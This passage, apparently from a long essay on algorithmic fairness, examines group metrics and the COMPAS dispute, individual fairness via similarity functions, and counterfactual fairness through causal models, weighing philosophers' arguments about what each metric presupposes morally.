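The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as an algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

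Any two of the standard metrics can hold together when base rates are equal, though they need not. When base rates differ, the possibilities are as follows.

| Pair | Both can hold only if |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | The prediction is uninformative |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Never |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | The prediction is perfect |
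| Balance and calibration within groups | The prediction is perfect |

Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold if the tool flags reoffenders at the same rate as everyone else, for example by tossing a coin. Kleinberg and colleagues overlook this case when they write that demographic parity conflicts with balance whenever base rates differ. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies both. A perfect predictor fails demographic parity because it flags exactly the people who will reoffend, who make up a larger share of one group.

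Demographic parity and predictive parity for both labels have no such exception. As with the bank's loans, they could both hold only if the base rates were equal.

The requirements for meeting both equalized odds and predictive parity depend on how predictive parity is defined. If it covers only the higher-risk label, as in Chouldechova's definition, a tool can meet both by having no false positives, even if it misses some reoffenders. For instance, it could flag 40% of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else. Chouldechova's statement of her result omits this case. If predictive parity also covers the low-risk label, the tool must flag every reoffender and nobody else.

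These results apply only to the metrics for which they were proved. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) proposed spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration that can hold alongside equalized odds in realistic cases. Anyone who adopts it avoids the contradiction but has to explain why fairness requires spanning rather than calibration.

### Why "treat like cases alike" supports both sides

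As with the bank's loans, both metrics fit "treat like cases alike", because the principle leaves open which defendants are alike. ProPublica in effect counted defendants as alike if they didn't reoffend, and among them the chance of avoiding a higher-risk label was 55% for Black defendants and 77% for white ones. Northpointe counted defendants as alike if they had the same label, and a higher-risk label predicted reoffending nearly equally well in both groups. In Baumann and colleagues' equation for group metrics, Q is the label and the justifying factor J is reoffending for ProPublica's test, and the two are swapped for Northpointe's.

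Each side also had a reason for its comparison. According to ProPublica, Northpointe called the errors ProPublica counted "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge can't act on a false positive rate without knowing who will reoffend. ProPublica answered from the point of view of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals, and quoted a law professor who said that the point of due process is to keep people from being falsely accused. These reasons concern whom a score should serve, and the maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't help in choosing between them.

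### Hedden's coins and Eva's base rates

Some philosophers argue that only one of these metrics is a requirement of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tested eleven of these metrics on an imaginary case. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden calls this method perfectly fair, since it ignores the rooms and nobody could predict better.

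He then supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results don't apply, yet the method fails every metric except calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes their flips harder to predict. If the method is fair, none of the ten metrics it fails can be necessary for fairness.

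This is a strong argument against the view that a gap in error rates is always unfair, but much weaker support for calibration, a criterion the method meets only because it can't violate it. Hedden's positive reason for requiring calibration is that an uncalibrated score would be better evidence of risk for one group than for another. He regards calibration as necessary for fairness but probably not sufficient. In a footnote he imagines that the coins are unlabeled and we know only that every coin in one room has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated method is then to score people by their room. By the same reasoning, giving every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39 would be calibrated within groups, even though it would judge people by race alone.

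In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues that we don't consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another requirement, base rate tracking, which says that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it intuitively unfair for a score to rate two groups the same when their risks differ. The entry argues, however, that fairness sometimes requires us to ignore such differences. Airports, for example, scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

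Base rate tracking also conflicts with ProPublica's standard. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking, though weaker than calibration, is incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. In the notation above, balance makes the difference between the groups' average scores equal to (y − x) times the difference between their base rates. If the base rates differ, the two differences are equal only when y − x is 1, which requires perfect predictions.

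### Hinsch: equal predictive values as the only test

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, makes the most direct case for Northpointe's side. He argues that a procedure treats people fairly if its predictive values are equal across groups, and that no other formal test is needed. He defended a test based on error rates in 2023 but now says this was a mistake.

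He starts from the idea that everyone should face the same risk of misclassification. He says the false positive rate is a poor measure of that risk because it applies only to people we already know to be negatives, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need a prediction. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he holds that an estimate of a person's risk should use all the available evidence. This includes the tool's flag, so the right figure is the share of flagged people who are negatives, which is 100% minus the PPV.

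Hinsch considers an air passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. For this passenger, the false positive rate is the chance that security will wrongly flag him. But the security staff don't know that he has no bomb, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what other people know about themselves.

He also argues that unequal error rates may come from a biased tool or simply from different base rates, and that only the predictive values can show which. He still treats unequal error rates as a matter of distributive justice, or how a society shares out benefits and burdens. If a hiring model overlooks more qualified women than men, the result may be unjust even though the procedure is fair. A single test would also prevent what he calls "fairness shopping", where developers pick whichever metric suits their business.

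The weak point is the step from equal risk to predictive values. In the COMPAS data, 22% of all Black defendants (805 of 3,696) and 14% of all white defendants (349 of 2,454) were false positives. Those were a defendant's risks before scoring, given only his race. Once he is labeled higher-risk, the risk that the label is wrong is 37% if he is Black and 41% if he is white. Who was worse off therefore depends on the moment at which we compare risks. Carnap's principle explains how to estimate a risk at a given moment, but it doesn't determine at which moment people's risks ought to be equal.

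Hedden's rooms are another problem for Hinsch, because the prediction method in that example has predictive values of 75% and 60%. Hinsch would have to call the method unfair to the people in room B or give up his test. So two philosophers who both reject equal error rates disagree about what fairness requires. Hinsch's test also applies to both higher-risk and low-risk predictions. COMPAS's predictive values differ by four percentage points for the higher-risk label and six for the low-risk label. Hinsch allows a range of tolerable differences but doesn't say how wide it is.

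Finally, Hinsch assumes that the model has a legitimate purpose and predicts something that decision-makers may reasonably consider. This is doubtful for COMPAS because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, predictive values could be equal for arrest but unequal for crime.

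### The cost of mistakes

Scholars who care about error rates usually connect the score to what a court does with it. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts that equal predictive accuracy gives a score the same meaning for each group. But she argues that this accuracy bears on what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we act. She prefers the balance between false positives and false negatives as a measure, because it reflects how much a decision-maker minds each kind of mistake. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and 0.5 times for white defendants.

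This looks as if the courts worried more about jailing harmless white people than about jailing harmless Black people. But Hellman treats such a difference only as a sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. A single cutoff will usually produce more false positives and fewer false negatives in the group with the higher base rate, even if the people who set it care equally about everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and that a difference in the ratio is prima facie evidence of unequal care.

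Like Hedden, Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but he also thinks that decision-makers should give equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group. If excessive bail does more harm to people in a poorer group, then on his view a court should use a different threshold for them. He and Hedden may not disagree much in practice, since Hedden allows that the best response to an unjust outcome is sometimes to keep the prediction and change the threshold.

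Whether a false positive harms anyone depends on how the score is used, which error rates don't show. If a higher-risk label brought drug treatment or help with housing instead of jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would get that help more often than similar white defendants, and white defendants might be the ones to complain.

Lazar and Stone (2023) give more weight to history. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening the predictions for others. People who endorse such a model, they argue, help to reinforce the earlier injustice. COMPAS labeled 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly, so on this view its fairness would depend largely on whether Northpointe could have closed that three-point gap and how much accuracy for white defendants would have been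 lost.

### Which groups?

The philosopher Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that calibration doesn't make a score mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and these facts don't determine what an 8 means for Emily.

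Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the tool for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it got wrong.

COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high-risk. A judge who relied on the calibration by race would still overestimate many women's risk of reoffending.

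Hu's objection also applies to Hinsch, who wants equal predictive values "across all demographic groups". An imperfect tool can achieve this only for a limited list of groups, and somebody has to choose the list. The objection doesn't help ProPublica either, since Hu argues that the same problem arises for any group metric that is supposed to show fairness to individuals. Eva answers that we are likely to care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex. This is sensible, but it is a judgment about which groups matter and doesn't come from the statistics.

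### The missing premise

The impossibility results show that a court can't have every kind of equality at once and so has to choose. The emptiness claim is about what could justify that choice, so the results don't prove it. The claim would still apply if Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate, because a choice of metric remains in Hedden's rooms, where base rates are equal.

If Hedden, Eva or Hinsch is right, the choice of metric is not arbitrary, but none of them reaches that conclusion from equality alone. Hedden defines unfairness as treating individuals worse because of their group. He designed his case so that everyone would agree that the number on the coin is what should count, but people disagree about whether a defendant's housing or friends should count. Eva relies on an intuition about groups that differ in risk, and Hinsch on the view that people should face equal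 risks of error once the tool has flagged them. According to the emptiness claim, a metric needs moral premises of this kind.

The case for equal error rates also rests on moral premises, such as equal care for each group and a duty not to reinforce past injustice. These premises better explain why a false positive matters when it leads to jail, but they are less definite. Hellman, and Babic and Johnson King, treat a gap in error ratios as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, so an auditor who agreed with them would still need to find out how the court weighed false positives against false negatives.

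In 2016, Northpointe and ProPublica defended their metrics only briefly, by appealing to what judges need and what defendants are owed. Neither explained why its concern should prevail over the other's. According to the encyclopedia entry, written after years of further debate, the literature on algorithmic fairness still "has a hole at its very center", because scholars seldom make clear what they think fairness requires. Hinsch is a clear exception, and stating his premise makes it easier to dispute.

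## Individual fairness: deciding who is similar

Group metrics compare averages, so a decision-maker can satisfy one and still treat particular people badly. A college could reach demographic parity by vetting applicants from one group carefully and picking applicants from the other at random. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued from cases like this that demographic parity is not enough, and proposed a condition on pairs of individuals:

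D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M is a model that gives each person a probability of each outcome. D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are, and d measures how much the people differ in ways relevant to the decision. If a bank can only approve or reject, D is the difference between their chances of approval. The formula is called a Lipschitz condition, and it means that if d is 0.1 for two applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

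The condition works with probabilities because strict cutoffs usually violate it. A bank that approves everyone above a threshold gives one applicant a 100% chance and another, whose score is slightly lower, no chance. To comply, the bank would have to let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, reports a similar complaint by Johnson and Jordan about legal rules, that a condition of this kind would forbid a minimum driving age.

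### The advertising network

Dwork and colleagues took their main example from a 2010 newspaper article about a company that tracked people's browsing, location and shopping. The company sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments. One of them, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. This raised the concern that Capital One might steer members of minorities toward worse offers, which is illegal.

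In the proposed scheme, the tracking company keeps the data and assigns people to segments, partly at random. Capital One states how much it would lose from each possible assignment. A standard optimization method then finds the assignments with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. Capital One can pursue whichever customers it likes, but if the distance d between two people is zero, it can't favor one over the other.

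All the protection therefore comes from d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to reflect who is truly similar or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also admitted that one of the hardest parts of their framework was justifying the assumption that such a function is available.

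Another of their examples shows how much harm a plausible d can permit. In round numbers, suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 belong to a minority, and that d sorts everyone by something like credit score into two clusters that are far apart. The lower cluster has 90 minority members and 90 other people, and the upper one has 10 and 810. A lender may show the lower cluster a less attractive loan, but it may also show them a hostile message designed to drive them away. It would then lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, while still treating similar people similarly.

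### Every model passes under some similarity function

Suppose a regulator requires individual fairness but lets the bank choose d. The bank can define d(x, y) as D(M(x), M(y)), where M is the model it already has. The condition then requires only that each number be no greater than itself, so the model passes. A bank that rejects every woman and approves every man can pass by using a d that puts men and women as far apart as possible. This d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and puts each person at distance zero from herself, so it meets the formal requirements that Dwork and colleagues set for a similarity function.

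A model that gives everyone the same chance passes under every d, because D is then always zero. Any model that treats two people differently fails under every d that puts them closer together than their chances are. "Treat similar people similarly" therefore rules out no model until someone supplies d. This is a mathematical version of Westen's point about "treat likes alike."

Suppose three people apply for a loan. Rosa has never missed a payment. Sam missed six while he was in the hospital, and Tom missed six with no such excuse. Model 1 counts every missed payment and gives Rosa a 90% chance of a loan and the two men 30% each. Model 2 leaves out payments missed because of illness and gives Rosa and Sam 90% and Tom 30%. The models correspond to two similarity functions, one that rates Sam as similar to Tom and one that rates him as similar to Rosa.

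| Pair | Gap in model 1 | Gap in model 2 | Distance by record | Distance excusing illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa and Sam | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Rosa and Tom | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sam and Tom | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If distance is based on the record, model 1 passes and model 2 fails, because model 2 treats Sam and Tom too differently. If distance leaves out payments missed because of illness, model 2 passes and model 1 fails, because model 1 treats Rosa and Sam too differently. A bank that rejects all three applicants passes under either measure. The inequality doesn't resolve the dispute over whether illness excuses a missed payment.

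The size of the distances matters too. If someone halved all the distances by record, model 1 would fail even that test, since 0.6 is more than 0.35. So whoever sets d has to decide both who resembles whom and how large a gap in treatment each difference between people can justify. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the choice of d contains all the moral assumptions of individual fairness. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, a mathematical paper from 2023, also argues that the condition is very weak for some choices of features and distance.

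### Asking people who is similar

People who can't write down a similarity function may still recognize similar cases. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) shows how to build d from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field but may be unable to explain her judgments. Since people find it hard to put numbers on similarity, the method relies mostly on easier questions, such as whether applicant a is more like b or c.

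The method picks one person as a reference point and uses the easy answers to rank everybody by distance from that person. It then asks a few numerical questions to turn the ranking into distances. If two people are 0.2 and 0.7 away from the reference person, they must be at least 0.5 apart, so the method records 0.5. This may understate the true distance, but that is safe because a smaller d only makes the condition stricter.

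Ilvento's results are purely mathematical, and most of them assume a single arbiter or several who always agree. She expects real arbiters to disagree, and suggests resolving small differences by taking the smaller of their distances. She recommends discussing large differences instead, and the loan example shows why. If one arbiter went by the record and the other excused illness, taking the smaller distances would put Sam within 0.1 of both Rosa and Tom. Rosa's and Tom's chances could then differ by at most 0.2, although both arbiters put them 0.7 apart. Taking the larger distances would be no better, because it would allow a model that gives Rosa and Tom a 90% chance and Sam 20%, which both arbiters would reject.

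*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) described research on learning d as scarce. Several studies that collected people's judgments have used American defendants' risk of reoffending as a test case. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), 43 undergraduates considered pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the person reoffended, and the researchers gave them no guidance about fairness. An algorithm then fitted a model whose predictions could differ by no more than a set amount on any pair that a student had selected. The researchers wanted to know how much accuracy the model would lose under this limit and how much the students' ideas of fairness varied. They reported results only for the defendants used to fit the model, so the loss of accuracy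 could be different for new defendants.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) compared several ways of learning d from people's judgments of defendants' risk. The methods predicted the ratings about equally well but differed in how consistently they handled questions about which of two defendants was more like a third. Risk ratings are forecasts, and people who agree that two defendants are equally likely to reoffend can still disagree about whether a court should treat them alike.

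A more recent paper, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), tests whether a feature such as race belongs in d by asking crowdworkers directly about fairness. They see pairs of defendants whom a similarity function rates as highly similar but who received very different risk scores, and judge whether the difference is fair. The researchers use these judgments to calculate a "badness" score for the function. If adding race makes the score significantly worse, they conclude that d should ignore race.

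In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles left out race, but the task heading named the group. A majority vote decided whether two defendants were similar, and a tie counted as "not similarly situated". Respondents also judged how large a score gap between similar defendants would be acceptable. The rule for ties is a moral choice, because it leaves the model freer to treat two people differently when the panel splits evenly.

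### What agreement among judges would prove

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that their algorithm converges quickly to the "ground truth metric". The algorithm learns from judges' answers to questions about whether one person is more like a second or a third, and allows for some random error in those answers. In this theorem, the true metric is just the function that generates the judges' answers, so if the judges were consistently racist, the algorithm would converge to their racist metric just as quickly.

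Agreement could still matter as evidence. Fleisher notes that moral philosophers routinely treat people's intuitions about cases as evidence that a theory must either fit or explain away. If many people independently judge that Sam is more like Rosa than like Tom, they may be responding to a good reason. But Fleisher also explains that adding more judges may not help, because averaging removes random errors but leaves in d any bias that most of the judges share. He recommends checking any learned function against group metrics, which may reveal a bias that is not visible in single pairs.

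Agreement could also give d some political authority, which seems to be what Dwork and colleagues had in mind when they cited Rawls and wrote of what society agrees on. People sometimes have reason to accept a rule they think is mistaken, because the right people adopted it in the right way. A few dozen students or paid annotators have no such authority over defendants in Florida, however well they agree. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Deciding who is similar then requires deciding whose opinion should count, which further surveys can't settle.

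### Fleisher's other objections

Fleisher mainly argues against the idea that individual fairness defines fairness. His counterexamples include a college that rejects everyone and a risk tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, yet those people could rightly complain of unfair treatment. Fish and Stark (2022) similarly object in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* that a model can treat everybody equally badly. One could reply that these cases are unjust rather than unfair. Fleisher answers that individual fairness would then be less relevant to making machine learning ethical, because it permits such obvious wrongs.

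Fleisher also compares two colleges that both take race into account. One learns from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each college satisfies the condition under its own d. Telling them apart requires a moral judgment about when race may count, and Fleisher identifies this need as the old problem of emptiness.

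Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science prizes. Claire then raises her test score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't decide. Fleisher measures each student's distance from an ideal applicant. Since the committee is undecided both times, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was before and as far as Claire is now. But Claire's higher score puts her closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can match the committee's judgments.

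This is a problem if d ranks applicants by merit, but d only has to limit how differently the college may treat two people. A committee that can't rank Bridget and Claire could set a small distance between them and give them similar chances. The objection still applies in part, because somebody must put a number on the difference between volunteering and science prizes, and it is unclear what would make that number correct.

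### Binns: individual and group fairness can express the same view

Many researchers think that individual and group fairness conflict. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) explains that when two groups have different scores, a college that equalizes admission rates will reject some applicants while admitting similarly qualified people from the other group. The paper offers a setting from 0, which leaves the scores unchanged, to 1, which equalizes the groups' score distributions.

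*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that the conflict is really between two views of why groups differ. If a college believes a gap in test scores comes from people's own choices, it can use the raw scores to measure similarity, or it can require calibration within groups. If it believes the gap comes from injustice, it can adjust the similarity function or require demographic parity. For example, if it thinks adversity lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points, it can count an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. Binns applies the same reasoning to a bank whose clerks have been more lenient with men who repay late than with women who do. The bank can correct for this in the similarity function or in its approval rates, and either way some men may complain that they lost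 a loan to a less qualified woman.

A theorem from Dwork and colleagues supports him. If two groups are the same size and each member of one can be paired with a member of the other at a distance of 0.3, individual fairness lets the chances of approval within a pair differ by at most 30 percentage points. The groups' approval rates therefore can't differ by more than that either. If an adjusted d puts the people in each pair at distance zero, individual fairness guarantees equal approval rates, which is demographic parity. With raw scores the distances may be large, and then individual fairness does very little to limit the gap between the groups' approval rates.

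Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness respects people as individuals while group metrics do not. He argues that a model that satisfies individual fairness still generalizes about people, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. A judge who looks at circumstances that nobody recorded can decide differently about two people whose recorded features are the same.

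He is right that neither family of metrics belongs to one moral view, but how he matches metrics to views is less secure. He says that equal false positive rates reflect the assumption that a gap comes from structural bias, but Weerts and colleagues link equalized odds for benefits such as loans with accepting the status quo. If experts connect the same metric with opposite assumptions, an auditor can't infer a bank's moral view from its choice of metric, so the bank has to state that view.

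### Does the framework make the judgment explicit?

Defenders of individual fairness can accept that d needs a prior moral judgment and still find the framework useful. Lenders and colleges already rely on ideas of similarity, for instance when they use credit scores, and Dwork and colleagues wanted those ideas made public. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) praises the framework for separating the legal and ethical questions from learning. Fleisher also finds it promising to use d to collect moral judgments and then use the condition to help identify violations.

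The condition also makes complaints easier to prove. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Once d is public, a rejected applicant can prove her complaint without knowing the approval rates of whole groups. She needs only one other applicant who was close to her under d and had a much better chance of approval.

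This defense works best when people write d themselves. A bank that publishes the rule "illness excuses missed payments" has stated a moral position that its customers can dispute. A function learned from arbiters, however, gives only distances. Ilvento regards fairness as something people can identify but not necessarily describe, so her arbiters don't have to give reasons, and Tom could learn that he is 0.7 away from Sam without learning why.

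## Counterfactual fairness: from law school grades to language models

Individual fairness compares an applicant with other applicants, so somebody has to decide which applicants are similar. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed comparing each applicant with herself as a member of another group, and requiring the same prediction for both. Nobody can observe her in the other group, so the metric relies on a causal model to estimate what she would have been like.

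### Three steps

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to cause the second. Kusner and colleagues write A for the protected characteristics, X for a person's other recorded features, Y for the recorded outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. U stands for background factors, which are unrecorded causes that no recorded variable influences. Each recorded variable has an equation that calculates its value from the values of its causes.

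The simplest example in "Counterfactual Fairness" is a car insurer that believes aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it will overcharge that group without looking at anyone's ethnicity.

To test a prediction about one person, an analyst takes three steps:

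1. Infer the person's background factors from her group and features.
2. Change her group in the model and leave the background factors alone.
3. Recompute her features, and then the prediction.

Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = 2A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A driver in the group has an X of 5, so her U is 3. If A were 0, her X would be 3. A premium based on X alone would then fall, so it is unfair to her. A premium based on X − 2A would stay the same. The insurer therefore has to use her ethnicity to cancel its effect on her choice of car. Kusner and colleagues prove this for linear models like the one above.

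In their notation, the metric requires:

P(Ŷ with A set to a, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′, given X = x and A = a)

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whose actual group is a. The equation must hold for every person, every possible prediction and every other group a′. It compares probabilities because an analyst can often only estimate U. A prediction that uses nothing influenced by group membership always satisfies the equation.

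### Predicting first-year grades

For a realistic example, Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's entrance exam score, grade-point average before law school and average grade in the first year. In the example, a school wants to predict the first-year average without bias from race or sex. The researchers believed that social factors bias all three numbers, so they couldn't use any of them directly.

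"Counterfactual Fairness" presents two fair models. "Fair K" assumes that a student's unobserved knowledge, race and sex all influence the exam score and both sets of grades. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that. "Fair Add" estimates a student's exam score and grade-point average from her race and sex, then predicts from how far her actual results are above or below those estimates. If the estimated exam score is 30 and she gets 33, the model uses the difference of 3.

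| Model | What it uses | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Exam score and earlier grades, relative to what race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large ones. The fair models' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. But the errors are measured against actual first-year grades, which the researchers also consider biased, so some of the lost accuracy is a failure to reproduce that bias.

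The researchers also tested the two ordinary models for counterfactual fairness. They simulated students with the knowledge model, changed each student's race or sex, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had very little effect on scores and grades in the simulation. The unaware model came closer to passing. The test shows how the two models would behave if the knowledge model were true. The researchers defend this method by arguing that studies of causal algorithms usually assume a true model and test against it.

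### What the arrows assume

The knowledge model has arrows from race and sex to test scores and grades but none to knowledge, so it assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. If one racial group has lower average exam scores, the model attributes the whole gap to an effect of race on scores, not to a difference in knowledge.

Someone else might think that segregated schools taught Black students less, and draw an arrow from race to knowledge. Knowledge would then be partly an effect of race, so Fair K would no longer be counterfactually fair. We can't tell from the data which graph is right. Kusner and colleagues stress that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones. They advise treating a causal model as a conjecture and revising it when new data contradict it.

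Drawing the arrows in the causal graph is partly a factual matter, but the metric also contains a moral assumption, that no effect of group membership may count. In the terms of Baumann and colleagues' equation, something can be a justifying factor if and only if group membership doesn't influence it. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a borrower who is more likely to default because prejudiced employers won't hire her. They say the bank should not hold her higher risk against her, since it results from a world in which people are punished for things outside their control.

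The bank could reply that she is still more likely to default. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, takes this worry seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He imagines a business owner who faces prejudice in the community where he wants to trade. A counterfactually fair prediction would discount that prejudice, but it might still make his business fail and leave him in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could take on some of the risk, or that banks could get tax incentives to lend. This is a reasonable way to share losses caused by prejudice, which may otherwise fall on the borrower the prediction was meant to treat fairly.

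The metric also doesn't determine which characteristics are protected. Silva calls this a value judgment that nobody should leave to an automated procedure.

### Fair and unfair paths

Many people think some effects of group membership are acceptable. Path-specific versions of the metric let the user mark each causal path from group to decision as fair or unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had her group been different along the unfair paths only. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), one unfair path runs from race to education to a test score to the decision.

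Suppose a university admits applicants who score at least 75, and an applicant from a disadvantaged group scores 70. Everyone agrees that belonging to this group lowered her score by 4 points through worse schools, 3 points through her choice of harder courses and 2 points through graders who mark the group down. The university could meet the fairness requirement by adding back the points she lost along unfair paths.

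| Paths marked unfair | Adjusted score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | Rejected |
| Graders | 72 | Rejected |
| Graders and schools | 76 | Admitted |
| All three | 79 | Admitted |

People who agree on every arrow and number in a causal diagram can still disagree about whether to admit the applicant, because they may disagree about which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* points out that if all paths are considered unfair, the requirement is the original counterfactual fairness. If no paths are considered unfair, every predictive model passes.

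Kusner and colleagues would let women's choice of more competitive courses explain a gap in admissions, because they regard that choice as free. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls toward certain subjects would consider the same causal path, from gender through course choice to admission, unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes how to extract the fair information from a person's features and build a predictor around it, but the method requires someone to decide first which paths are fair.

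### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual causal test for discrimination as asking whether a person would have been treated worse "had their race and only their race been different". Lily Hu, the philosopher who criticized calibration, and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this test makes sense. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they argue that causal graphs treat sex as a separate variable that can be changed alone to trace the consequences, which they think is a mistake about what sex is.

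On a view like theirs, being a woman in a particular society consists partly of how families, schools and employers treat women, so that treatment is part of the category rather than an effect of it. If an analyst asks what a woman's grades would have been had she been a man, it is unclear which facts about her life are part of being a woman and which are effects of it.

Their objection doesn't depend on whether changing someone's race is practical. Kohler-Hausmann explains this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, named after a television sketch in which the comedian passes as a white man. She thinks most critics of the causal model of discrimination have made the wrong argument, that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. The sketch shows that people can get around such limits, and she thinks the model would still be wrong.

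Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They describe a change of race in a model as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be feasible even if all of them together are not. For example, employers can randomize the names on job applications, which changes how they perceive an applicant's race. Silva rejects the argument that race can't be a cause because it has many aspects, calling it an "old favorite zombie." But neither reply fully answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who question whether the category is separate from its supposed effects at all.

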